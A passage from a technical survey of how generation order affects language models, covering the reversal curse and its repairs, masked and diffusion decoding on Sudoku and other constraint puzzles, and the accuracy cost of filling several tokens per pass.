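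### Training on reversed text

The most direct repair is to train on the text backwards as well as forwards. Reversing all the tokens doesn't work, though. Left-to-right models that Kitouni and colleagues trained this way still scored 0% in the backward direction on both the pairs and the biographies. Reversing "Daphne Barrington" gives "Barrington Daphne", so the model learns to produce the name backwards. To answer a normal question, it must read the description and then produce the name in its usual order.

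In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that collecting more ordinary text is not enough, because most facts appear rarely even in a training set of trillions of tokens. They instead train the model on every word twice, once in each direction, and keep chosen parts, such as names, intact when they reverse the text. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. They also did better on standard tasks than standard models trained on the same text, though this took more computation.

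This method requires finding the names in advance, and it can also teach a model the false rule that relations hold in both directions. "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, so a model that ignores direction will confuse A and C. When they reversed the order of the entities without marking the reversed text, the model confused the two in 44% of cases. When they added markers around the reversed text, it answered every question correctly.

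### Masked and diffusion models

The training objective also affected how well larger models answered reversed questions. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on reversed questions about invented people, while Llama scored 0%. Fine-tuning Llama with a bidirectional objective raised its score by about 70 points.

The best-known result for diffusion comes from LLaDA, and its developers report it in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025). They collected 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems, gave each model one line, and asked for the next or the previous one, without any extra training. The scores are in percent.

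| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA's gap is only 6.4 points, against 48.4 for GPT-4o, mainly because LLaDA is much worse at continuing a poem. It leads Qwen2.5 by just 4.4 points at producing the previous line, which is still notable because GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 were trained on far more data. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective, though, because the models also learned the poems from different texts.

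Jeon and colleagues ran a more controlled test in which every model learned the same facts in the same single order. The table gives forward accuracy, then backward accuracy, in percent. T-REx is a set of facts on many subjects.

| Facts in training | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 76.7 / 48.3 | 62.0 / 50.0 | 99.0 / 3.0 |
| Child, then parent | 87.7 / 43.7 | 83.0 / 54.0 | 100.0 / 1.0 |
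| T-REx | 92.3 / 81.5 | 83.0 / 35.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

The diffusion models did much better backwards but somewhat worse forwards. Dream may have done poorly on T-REx because its developers built it from a left-to-right model.

He, Wei and colleagues (2026) conclude in *DiffER* that diffusion models also suffer from the reversal curse, contrary to Jeon and colleagues. They trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then on one question about each statement. It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 46.7% of the time and "Whose parent is B?" 24.9%. Jeon and colleagues found a reverse score close to 46.7% for the same model. The two groups disagree mainly because He, Wei and colleagues compare LLaDA's reverse accuracy with its forward accuracy, while Jeon and colleagues compare it with the reverse accuracy of left-to-right models.

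Direction also explains only part of the drop that He and colleagues found. LLaDA scored 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer and direction as the question it trained on, so unfamiliar wording alone was enough to lower accuracy that far. Another 27% of the errors involved names that the model had put together wrongly, which can happen when it learns the parts of a name separately. He and colleagues' method, which hides whole names at once and adds some reversed facts, raised the two reverse scores only slightly in the same comparison, to 49.8% and 26.3%.

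### What the model has to predict

These repairs change several things at once, including the direction of attention and the tokens that the model has to predict. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, separated the two. Their training sets stated many facts in both directions, to teach the model that the relations are reversible, and the test facts only as "A, then B". They compared two methods:

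- A masked model with bidirectional attention fills in hidden tokens.
- A left-to-right model reads a copy of the statement with some words blanked out and then has to write the complete statement. It keeps causal attention and next-token prediction.

They then repeated both experiments without ever hiding A. The table gives percent accuracy on reversed questions. Models with ordinary left-to-right training scored close to zero on all three sets.

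| Facts | Masked model | Left to right with blanked copy | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column shows that bidirectional attention is not enough. When A was always visible in training, the masked model's reverse accuracy fell to zero. It could still use the words on both sides of a blank, but it never practised finding A from B. By contrast, the left-to-right model reached 99.5% on the abstract symbols without bidirectional attention. Its lower scores on the other two sets are weaker evidence because the methods used different pretrained models there.

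This may also explain some of LLaDA's trouble in He and colleagues' experiment. In the second stage of training, the question was always visible and the model filled in only the answer, B, so that stage didn't train it to predict A.

### How the prediction transfers

When a masked model trains on "A is B", it may have to fill in `? is B`, but this doesn't fully explain how it could answer a reversed question, which looks more like `B is ?`. The missing name is the same, but it now comes after B. Jeon and colleagues point out that a model could in principle learn to solve the first and fail at the second.

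In their one-layer model, a token B at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score for A at the blank in position $i$. The weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention that the blank pays to B, and it depends on their positions. The score $Y_{A,B}$ does not. Training on `? is B` raises $Y_{A,B}$, and `B is ?` uses the same score, so the second problem benefits from training on the first as long as the blank still attends to B.

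They prove this for a small training step. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the model's predictions for the two blanks, and let $e_A$ be the correct prediction, with probability 1 on A. The gradients of the two losses with respect to the scores that B gives have the inner product

$$\alpha_1\alpha_2\,\langle p_1 - e_A,\; p_2 - e_A\rangle,$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the attention weights on B. Both differences are negative at A and positive everywhere else, so every term in the product is positive. A step that lowers the first loss through these scores therefore lowers the second as well.

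The explanation predicts that transfer will suffer if a token's position affects the information it passes on, because the model then lacks a single $Y_{A,B}$ for all positions. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer masked models on sequences of ten tokens, always in one order, and varied only how the model represented position. All of them scored above 98% in the trained order. With learned absolute positions, which get mixed into the information a token passes on, reverse accuracy was 11.5%. With RoPE, the method used in LLaDA and Dream, it was 43.1%. With ALiBi, which adjusts attention by distance, it was 99.8%. A one-layer left-to-right model had a reverse accuracy of 0%.

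This is good evidence for the mechanism in small models, but the evidence for large ones is less direct. During fine-tuning of LLaDA and Dream, the forward and reverse gradients pointed in similar directions, and the probability of the correct reverse answer rose. The theory doesn't predict how high that probability will get.

### One fact or two?

Coda-Forno and colleagues also asked whether a model that passes the reversal test has learned one fact or two. They compared the model's internal state when about to produce B from A with its state when about to produce A from B, and found the two far apart. Using a linear classifier, they also found no consistent change that turned a fact into its reverse. The change from a fact to its reverse resembled a change to an unrelated fact in the left-to-right model, and a change to another fact about the same entity in the masked model. They conclude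 that both models store the two directions as separate entries. However, they measured distances on only 20 facts, and a nonlinear connection could still exist.

This is compatible with the shared score in Jeon and colleagues' theory, although the two seem to conflict. In the theory, `? is B` and `B is ?` share a score, and the missing item in both is A. Finding B from A depends on a different score, $Y_{B,A}$. Masked diffusion learns the two scores separately because it sometimes hides A and sometimes B. The theory also predicts that reverse accuracy will collapse if training never hides A.

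On the abstract symbols, the masked model reliably learned to reverse facts only when training hid both A and B; hiding only A was not enough. The one-layer theory does not explain why B must be hidden too.

### A rival account

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that left-to-right prediction is not the root cause of models' failure to reverse facts. They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on facts in which each person was a single unit with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents that person in the network. The models saw many facts in both directions, then were tested on reversing facts they had seen in only one. They did this well, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer) between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first.

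Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-token name, with each token shared by ten people. Standard models now scored 0.0%, regardless of depth. Both experiments used the same training order, so order can't be the whole explanation.

They blame two weaknesses in how transformers bind information to a concept. The first is inconsistency. A network builds its representation of a person in its early layers when it reads the name, and in its late layers when it is about to write the name. Nothing forces the two representations to match, so what the model learns about Mary Lee Pfeiffer as an answer doesn't carry over to her as a subject. When each person is a single unit, one embedding can presumably serve both roles. The proof for the one-layer left-to-right model also stops applying in that case, because it assumes that the scores for the two directions are independent.

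The second weakness is entanglement. Suppose two people with similar names have representations $a$ and $b$, which the network builds from the same weights using activation patterns $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the patterns stay fixed, a training step of size $\eta$ on the loss $L$ changes the first representation by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

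The first term is the intended update. The second comes from learning about the other person and grows with the overlap between the two patterns.

To test the account, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the representation of the next concept instead of the tokens of its name. This makes the two roles match, and the model learned to reverse facts without seeing them reversed or using bidirectional attention. Its accuracy fell as more people shared each name token, and with 20 people per token, accuracy could drop to near zero in deeper models. A memory layer that keeps similar names apart recovered much of the lost accuracy. The layer did not help a standard model, so the mismatch between the two roles seems to be the main obstacle and entanglement a further one.

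Wang and Sun regard reversed text and masking as workarounds, because the model still doesn't store the fact as one piece. The separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found support this view, but it is compatible with the order-based account. If a network represents a name separately as subject and as answer, it has to learn each direction, and left-to-right training on one order teaches only one. The order-based account is more useful to anyone training a model today, because it shows what to add to the training data.

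Wang and Sun's repair is far from general use. They had to tell the model where in the text each concept was, and their memory layer assumes that every name belongs to exactly one concept. That assumption constantly fails in ordinary text, where two people can share a name and one person can have several.

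## Sudoku and other constraint puzzles

On a path-star graph, the easy place to start is always next to the goal. Constraint puzzles also have easy starting points, but their locations vary from puzzle to puzzle. No fixed generation order suits every puzzle, so a model has to find a new order each time.

### A small example

A 4×4 Sudoku must contain the numbers 1 to 4 once in each row, each column and each 2×2 corner box. Take this one:

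```
_ _ _ 4
_ 4 1 2
2 _ _ _
_ _ _ 1
```

The top-left cell could be 1 or 3, based on the numbers in its row, column and box. The cell below it must be 3 because its row already contains 4, 1 and 2, so the top-left cell must be 1.

A left-to-right model that writes the grid row by row has to start with the top-left cell. To get it right, the model must work out that the cell below is a 3, which it won't write until four cells later. It also needs that 3 to fill the second cell, which could otherwise be 2 or 3. If it guesses 3 for the first cell, it gets stuck at the third. The box around the third cell already contains 4, 1 and 2, so only a 3 would fit there, and the row now has one.

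A model that can fill the cells in any order never has to think more than one step ahead. The given numbers are enough to place all four 3s. After that, four more cells have only one possible value each, including the top-left cell, and then so do the last two:

```
1 2 3 4
3 4 1 2
2 1 4 3
4 3 2 1
```

Writing row by row does little harm when it requires only one extra deduction, which a trained network can easily make. But on a 9×9 grid with more than fifty blanks, the first cell may depend on a long chain of deductions, and a left-to-right model that answers directly has to complete the chain before it writes anything.

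### Easy to check, hard to start

The same problem appears in Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Take

$$(x_1 \lor x_2)\land(\lnot x_2 \lor x_3)\land \lnot x_3,$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The last part makes $x_3$ false, the middle part then makes $x_2$ false, and the first part makes $x_1$ true. A model that writes the values in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ needs all three deductions before its first token. In the opposite order, it needs one deduction per token.

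Many formulas have no such chain. Setting $x_1$ to true is then a correct first step only if some choice of the other values makes the whole formula true. Determining whether such a choice exists means solving another satisfiability problem with just one variable fewer. Checking a finished answer takes only a single pass through the formula.

Suppose a model could solve any formula that has a solution, using computation that grows only polynomially with the formula's length. We could then test whether any formula has a solution by letting the model write an answer and checking it, because a failed check would mean that no solution exists. Under the standard assumption that P and NP are different, no method this efficient can work for every formula. Lin, Jaech and colleagues developed the general argument in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021). They concluded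 that some sets of strings are easy to check, but that no left-to-right model using only polynomial computation per token can represent them, however long it trains, unless its parameters grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the string.

The satisfiability argument doesn't depend on the order in which the model writes the values. A diffusion model that fills them in over a limited number of passes faces the same barrier. A flexible order helps when a puzzle has an easy place to start, and the hardest formulas have none. (The 3-SAT problems used to test multi-token prediction had only seven variables, so this barrier didn't affect them.)

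Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Kim and colleagues looked for simple random data in which hard predictions are typical. In one example, each sequence assigns a random colour to every node of a graph and also states which pairs of nodes have different colours. If the colours come first, every prediction is easy, because the colours are independent and the statements follow from them. If the model gets some of the statements and has to recover the colours, it faces a colouring puzzle. With five colours, the difficult range is between about 13.2 and 16 statements per node. The statements then contain enough information to beat guessing, but no efficient method can make use of it. With more statements, the puzzle becomes easier again. (The result relies on an unproven prediction from statistical physics.)

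### Choosing the next cell

A masked diffusion model predicts every blank on every pass, so it can compare the blanks before it commits to one. Let $p_i(v)$ be the probability that it gives to value $v$ at position $i$. The most common form of adaptive decoding fills the position with the highest top probability,

$$\max_v\, p_i(v).$$

Kim and colleagues proposed using the margin between the two likeliest values, $v_1$ and $v_2$, instead:

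$$p_i(v_1)-p_i(v_2).$$

In the small Sudoku, a model that considered only the direct constraints would give 1 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each in the top-left cell. In the cell below, it would give 3 a probability of 1, so both rules would fill that cell first.

The rules can disagree when the model's predictions are less certain. Suppose that one blank in a 9×9 grid has a probability of 0.50 for 3 and 0.49 for 7, while another has 0.45 for 6 and about 0.07 for each of the other eight digits. The top-probability rule fills the first blank, even though 3 and 7 are almost equally likely there, whereas the margin rule fills the second because 6 is much more likely than any other digit.

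Kim and colleagues explain that several values in a Sudoku cell often have similar probabilities, and that the margin then measures the model's uncertainty better. This can't be the full explanation, because if the probabilities were accurate, the 3 would be right 50% of the time and the 6 only 45%, so the margin rule would choose the riskier cell. The rule helps only if a clear favourite is right more often than its probability implies. That seems plausible for a small network that ranks the right digit first but still gives the others some probability.

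Before turning to real puzzles, they tested adaptive decoding on artificial sequences of 300 tokens. Some tokens were random values, and each of the others was a statement of whether three particular values were not all equal. A model that writes a statement too early has to find values to fit it later. With 25 random values, 78.06% of the statements were correct when the tokens were generated in random order, and 93.76% were correct with adaptive decoding. With 100 random values, the figures were 62.84% and 88.91%. Guessing without looking at the values gets 75%, which is better than random order did with 100 values.

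### Small models trained on puzzles

The training puzzles came from Shah and Dikkala (2024), *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, who trained left-to-right models on the steps of a solver, a program that repeatedly looks for a cell it can settle and fills it in. Such a model still writes from left to right, but it writes a list of moves instead of the rows of the grid, so the easy cells can come first. Their model solved 94.21% of Sudoku puzzles completely. A linear probe on its internal states could also recover the values still possible in a given cell.

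Kim and colleagues compared models of this kind with masked diffusion models. They also used Zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. Kim and colleagues did not report a score for the plain left-to-right model on the hard Sudokus.

| Model and order | Sudoku | Hard Sudoku | Zebra |
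|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, no solver steps | 9.73 | – | 80.31 |
| Left to right, solver's order | 87.18 | 32.57 | 91.17 |
| Diffusion, random order | 6.88 | 3.62 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion, top probability | 18.51 | 9.44 | 98.5 |
| Diffusion, margin | 89.49 | 49.88 | 98.3 |

The left-to-right models had 42 million parameters. The diffusion models had only 6 million for Sudoku and 19 million for Zebra puzzles.

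All the diffusion scores for Sudoku come from the same trained network. In random order it did slightly worse than the plain left-to-right model, but with the margin rule it solved almost nine puzzles in ten. The network had therefore learned what it needed to solve most of the puzzles, and the low scores resulted from the generation order.

The plain left-to-right model's failure is harder to classify, but left-to-right generation alone doesn't explain it. The model trained on solver steps also generates from left to right, and it scored close to the best diffusion model. However, that model needed training data that gave a good order for each puzzle, and producing this data requires a solver. The diffusion model found a good order during generation without having that information in its training data.

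Generation order mattered much less for Zebra puzzles. The plain left-to-right model already solved 80.31%, and the two adaptive rules did equally well.

The ordinary Sudoku set contains only puzzles that the solver can finish with seven fixed strategies and no guessing. The hard set contains the remaining puzzles from the same collection, which need another strategy, trial and error, or both. None of the models trained on the hard set. Both methods were less accurate on it, but accuracy fell more for the left-to-right model trained on the solver's steps than for the diffusion model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model learned more about the puzzle because it had to fill in many different combinations of blanks. The solver's steps may also have made the left-to-right model rely on the seven strategies, which are not enough for the hard puzzles.

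Scores on different Sudoku collections are not comparable. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) reports that a diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved 100% of the paper's puzzles using the top-probability rule. Kim and colleagues used the same rule with a model of the same size and solved 18.51% of their own puzzles. They conclude that the earlier puzzles were much easier.

### Does the margin rule work elsewhere?

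The margin rule's 71-point advantage on Sudoku is surprisingly large, because the two rules mostly agree when at least one cell is nearly certain. If the likeliest value in a cell has a probability of 0.95, its margin is at least 0.90, so the margin rule will then never choose a cell whose likeliest value has a probability below 0.90. The rules can differ greatly only when no cell is nearly certain, or when the model fills several cells per pass and has to include some doubtful ones.

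Later experiments found no comparable advantage. *Scheduling Thoughts* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a billion-parameter diffusion model on a million puzzles from another collection. *Where-to-Unmask* (Asano, Kozuno and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two general diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, to solve Sudokus. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both rules on Countdown problems with four or five numbers. The table gives the percentage solved, with Kim and colleagues' result in the first row.

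| Model and puzzle | Random order | Top probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6M model, Sudoku | 6.88 | 18.51 | 89.49 |
| 1B model, Sudoku | 62.7 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| LLaDA 8B, Sudoku | 0 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Dream 7B, Sudoku | 0 | 21.0 | 11.0 |
| 6M model, Countdown, four numbers | 6.7 | 47.4 | 50.8 |
| 6M model, Countdown, five numbers | 0.3 | 21.4 | 21.3 |

Choosing the surest position first beat random order every time, so that finding is more dependable than the margin rule's advantage. The margin rule was far ahead only in Kim and colleagues' Sudoku experiment. It was level or slightly ahead in three of the other rows, slightly behind in one, and well behind with Dream. Its large advantage there probably reflects something about that model, its puzzles or the number of cells it filled per pass, rather than Sudoku in general.

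Asano and colleagues also made their two fine-tuned models fill the grid strictly from left to right, and neither solved any of the puzzles. Their bidirectional attention let them attend to the whole grid, but this didn't help when they had to fill the cells in a bad order. However, the models had trained on randomly placed blanks, which gave them little practice at that order, so the result doesn't show how well a model trained to generate from left to right could do.

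### Learning a better order

Rules based on confidence consider only the next step. They fill the safest cell, even if a slightly riskier one would make the rest of the grid much easier. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network to choose the next cell, while leaving the diffusion model unchanged. For a correct solution $x$ and an order $\sigma$, the reward was

$$R(x,\sigma)=\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\big(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(t-1)}\big).$$

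An order earns a high reward if the diffusion model assigns high probability to each correct digit at the step where it is filled in. With a perfect model, every order would earn the same reward by the chain rule, so there would be nothing to learn. The method works by choosing orders that avoid the predictions the diffusion model makes badly.

After training on 1,000 puzzles, the extra network raised the share of solved puzzles to 91.8%, from 82.0% with the best fixed rule. An order based on human solving logic reached only 76.6%, worse than filling the cell the model was surest of, so a step that is obvious to a person isn't always easy for the model to predict.

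Xu and colleagues then trained the diffusion model itself further, on grids filled in a fixed order instead of grids with random blanks. The score rose to 97.5% with the learned order and rose even more with the human order, from 76.6% to 97.8%. The human order had done badly before because the model had not been trained on the partly filled grids that this order produces.

The reward shares a weakness with teacher forcing, because it fills in the correct digit at every step, whatever the model would have written.

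Asano and colleagues asked how good the order could be if one already had the solution. At each step they filled the cell with the highest value of

$$p_i(x_i)-\max_{v\neq x_i} p_i(v),$$

where $x_i$ is the correct digit. Whenever this number is positive, the model's favourite digit is the right one. With this order, LLaDA and Dream both solved 99.5% of the Sudokus, compared with 11% for the ordinary margin rule.

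This result shows that a good order almost always exists, but not that anyone could find it without solving the puzzle first. The procedure uses the solution to skip any cell the model is about to get wrong, as long as there is another it would get right. Even a weak model might finish many grids with that much help, so the result doesn't mean that the models had almost mastered Sudoku and only lacked a good order.

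Asano and colleagues tried to train a planner to imitate this order without access to the solution. The planner raised LLaDA's score on GSM8K from 60.5% to 70.5%, but on Sudoku it scored 8.5%, slightly below the margin rule's 11%.

### Filling several cells at once

A model that fills several cells in one pass can't base each choice on the others. If two neighbouring blanks could each be 1 or 2 and the model picks each digit independently with equal probability, it writes the same digit twice half the time.

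In *Token Time Continuous Diffusion for Language Modeling*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2026) measured the effect with 6-million-parameter models on puzzles that start with about 25 of the 81 cells filled in. They chose which cells to fill by entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible values. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with different numbers of passes.

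| Method | 2 passes | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, random order | 0.62 | 2.73 | 8.79 | 20.09 |
| Masked diffusion, lowest entropy first | 11.65 | 68.29 | 92.90 | 97.30 |
| Continuous model | 31.51 | 61.33 | 65.85 | 68.46 |

With 16 passes, masked diffusion fills three or four cells at a time and still solves nearly every puzzle, because many cells can safely be filled together, like the four 3s in the small example. With two passes, it has to fill about 28 cells at once, and many of those depend on each other.

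Bansal and Sanghavi's own model, in the last row, gradually refines all the cells and fixes none until the end. It did best with two passes but fell behind with more.

### Large general models

A network with 6 million parameters, trained only on puzzles, can score highly when every example has the same length and rules. It doesn't have to read the rules, work out a layout for the answer or do any other task, so its score doesn't show that a general diffusion model will find a good order for an unfamiliar problem. Asano and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which were more than a thousand times larger, reached only 10.5% to 21% with the usual rules.

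Zhong and colleagues compared large general models on 100 randomly generated Sudokus and told them to output only the finished grid, without reasoning. The 100-billion-parameter LLaDA solved 78, and Qwen3-Next, a left-to-right model with 80 billion parameters, solved 63. With so few puzzles, each score could be off by eight or nine points in either direction.

If LLaDA used its usual 32-token blocks, it had to finish the top rows before it could fill in any cell near the bottom, so the freedom to fill in cells in any order may not explain its lead. Qwen3-Next had no such freedom and still solved most of the puzzles, so it must have done much of the work internally.

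Zhong and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller models on just 50 puzzles. These are the numbers of test puzzles solved after different numbers of passes through the training set (a dash means they gave no score):

| Model | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 9 | 31 | 65 | 80 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B (left to right) | 0 | 0 | – | 15 | 17 | 55 |

They found a similar pattern on a 5×5 grid of interlocking arithmetic, where three rows and three columns must each form a correct equation. After five passes, Dream solved 40% of the grids and LLaDA 8B solved 42%, while Qwen3-8B solved none. After ten, Qwen3-8B reached 25%. Without fine-tuning, though, Qwen3-Next did best, solving 26.32%, while a 16-billion-parameter LLaDA solved 15.79%.

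The diffusion models learned from far fewer passes than the left-to-right model, which was still improving at the end and so was capable of learning the task. Zhong and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than scale for such tasks, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from models with different pretraining, tested on 100 puzzles.

The puzzles also seem to have been fairly easy. The example Zhong and colleagues print has 40 of its 81 cells filled in. Dream solved 80% of their test puzzles after fine-tuning, whereas Asano and colleagues' version of the same model solved at most 21% of a different collection.

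### When a guess has to be undone

Some puzzles reach a point where none of the solver's strategies can settle another cell. A conventional program then guesses a value, follows the consequences and, if it runs into a contradiction, erases everything back to the guess and tries another value. Plain masked diffusion can't do this because it never changes a filled cell, so even with adaptive decoding it can delay a doubtful choice but not undo it.

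Early mistakes are the most damaging. Asano and colleagues had a model follow the order based on the solution for 90% of the steps and a random order for the rest. Accuracy generally fell much further when the random steps came near the beginning, because every later prediction then built on the wrong digits.

Even so, Kim and colleagues' model solved 49.88% of the hard Sudokus without ever erasing a cell. Some of those puzzles may have needed an unfamiliar strategy rather than a guess. Whether a puzzle requires guessing also depends on the solver. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so a capable enough network could work out any cell without writing down trial values.

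A model that can change its earlier answers does better on the same puzzles. Ren and colleagues built one that stores its working state as a set of continuous numbers for the whole grid. At each step it

1. refines these numbers,
2. reads off a digit for every cell,
3. replaces some of the digits with random ones, fewer as it nears the end, and
4. uses the result as a guide for the next refinement.

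The model can change any digit until the last step. With 6 million parameters, it solved 94.21% of the ordinary Sudokus (by coincidence, the same score as Shah and Dikkala's model) and 72.41% of the hard ones. CCDD, an earlier model that also combines continuous numbers with tokens, scored 94.65% and 70.73% when retrained at the same size. The new model beat masked diffusion under the margin rule by about five points on the ordinary puzzles and more than 20 on the hard ones, as one would expect if revising cells matters most when the model has to guess.

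Ren and colleagues also tested a version that used masks instead of random digits and filled the cells it was most confident about first. It solved 75.59% of the ordinary puzzles and 48.25% of the hard ones with the margin rule. They attribute the drop both to the confidence-first rule, which prevents the model from revising cells, and to the masks, which give it less information than provisional digits would. Because both factors change at once, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from undoing wrong guesses.

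## What free generation order costs

Filling the easiest blank first helped masked diffusion models solve Sudoku, but free generation order has drawbacks. A model that can start anywhere has to train on gaps that a left-to-right model never fills. It usually fills several blanks per pass to save time, and tokens chosen in the same pass may be inconsistent with each other. Always filling the easiest blank first can also make a model give much the same answer on every attempt.

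### Causes and consequences

Some data are easy to predict in one order and very hard to predict in another. Kim and colleagues study this with sequences that contain two kinds of token. The causes are random and independent of each other. Each consequence follows from the causes by a rule that a network can easily learn:

$$x_1,\dots,x_N \sim p_{\text{prior}} \text{ (independently)},\qquad x_{N+j}\sim\mathcal{O}_j(x_1,\dots,x_N)$$

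Every prediction is easy when the model generates causes before consequences. It can only guess the causes, and the rules then determine the consequences. But masked training also produces examples that hide the causes and show some of the consequences, so the model has to work backwards to infer the causes.

Suppose that the causes are bits and each consequence is a statement that the sum of a few of them is odd or even. For the bits 1, 0, 1, the sum of the first two is odd, the sum of the last two is odd, and the sum of the first and third is even. Working out each statement from the bits takes one short sum. Recovering the bits from the statements means solving a system of equations, which is routine if all the statements are true. If some are wrong and there are very many bits, nobody knows an efficient method, and computer scientists usually assume that none exists.

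The graph-colouring example from the last section has the same structure, with the colours as causes and the statements that two nodes differ as consequences. Kim and colleagues prove that, within a certain range of masking rates, the probability that masking produces an intractable problem does not shrink to zero as the sequence grows. These problems stay intractable even for a method given every rule behind the data, so more training data can't help.

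The conjecture from statistical physics behind this proof concerns belief propagation, an algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate for each node using the estimates for the node's neighbours. When the number of statements per node is between two critical values, belief propagation that starts from random estimates gets stuck in a poor solution, although a better one exists. The conjecture is that no other efficient method can reach the better solution.

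The theorem covers a very small share of training examples. With 1,000 nodes and five colours, the hard range is about 98.0% to 98.3% of tokens hidden, and a uniformly drawn masking rate falls inside it about once in 300 examples. The proof also requires every colour to be hidden, which happens less than once in ten million draws at those rates. The puzzle probably stays hard when a few colours are visible, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

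The hard range of masking rates matters more during generation, because a sampler that fills blanks in random order must pass through every rate between an empty sequence and a full one. Adaptive decoding can avoid this difficulty by postponing a hard prediction until other tokens have made it easy.

### Text out of order

Kim and colleagues tested whether ordinary text also has a preferred order. They trained transformers on a large public text collection, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, with one fixed order per model. Some orders were completely random, and others were reading order with about 205 or 45 random swaps. All these models used causal attention, with learned position embeddings instead of RoPE because RoPE favours reading order. For each computing budget, the researchers tried several model sizes and kept the lowest loss.

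Random orders led to a higher loss than reading order, and the gap narrowed as the number of swaps fell. Xue and colleagues found the same ranking at a single network size, and this experiment extends it to a range of computing budgets. The gap shows that some orders are harder to learn, but not that any prediction in ordinary text is intractable. Predicting a word in the middle of a missing paragraph well may only take more data or a larger network.

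Masked diffusion also had a higher loss than left-to-right training, but not much higher than training in a single random order, even though it had to learn all orders at once. Kim and colleagues suggest that practice at filling one kind of gap helps a model fill the others. The enormous number of prediction problems in masked training therefore makes the harm to performance look larger than it is.

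A masked model trained equally on all orders still predicts text best in reading order. When Kim and colleagues scored text with a 170-million-parameter masked model, its loss was 3.171 from left to right, 3.212 in an order with one swap for every ten tokens, and 3.245 in random order. Perplexity was therefore about 8% higher in random order than from left to right, a noticeable but not severe increase.

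### Tokens that have to match

Diffusion models can fill blanks in any order without filling several per pass, but they usually do both because speed is one of their main attractions. Filling several blanks per pass leads to errors when the tokens depend on each other, as neighbouring Sudoku cells do.

Zhong and colleagues give a lower bound on this cost. Let $X$ be the text so far and $Y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ the tokens that the model fills in one pass. The model draws each token from its own distribution, so the probability it gives to the whole group is a product of separate probabilities. Even the best such product differs from the true distribution by at least

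$$\min_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(y_i\mid X)-H(Y\mid X).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and the left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The right-hand side is the sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of the group as a whole.

Suppose two tokens must match, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each token has one bit of entropy, and so does the pair, because the only possible outcomes are 00 and 11. The bound is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The model does best by giving 0 and 1 equal probability in both places, which produces 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, so half of its outputs are wrong. With eight tokens that must all match, the bound is seven bits, and only one output in 128 is right.

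A larger network can't get below this bound, because the bound holds even when every separate prediction is perfect. The bound is zero if the model fills one token per pass, or if the tokens in a pass don't depend on each other once the context is known.

A model can also avoid mismatches by giving up variety. If it writes 0 with a probability of 0.9 in both places, 82% of its pairs match. If it always writes 0, every pair matches, but it never produces 11. This is even worse by the formula's measure, because the model gives zero probability to an output that should appear half the time. The loss of variety may not matter to a user who wants only one correct answer.

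To measure how much parallel filling lowers accuracy, Hou and Kwok made three block diffusion models generate strictly from left to right and varied only the number of tokens per pass. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks.

| Tokens per pass | Fast-dLLM v2 7B | SDAR 8B | LLaDA2.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.3 | 78.0 | 85.7 |
| Variable | 69.6 | 77.0 | 84.9 |
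| 2 | 49.5 | 57.7 | 76.5 |
| 3 | 34.4 | 34.7 | 69.0 |
| 4 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 61.6 |

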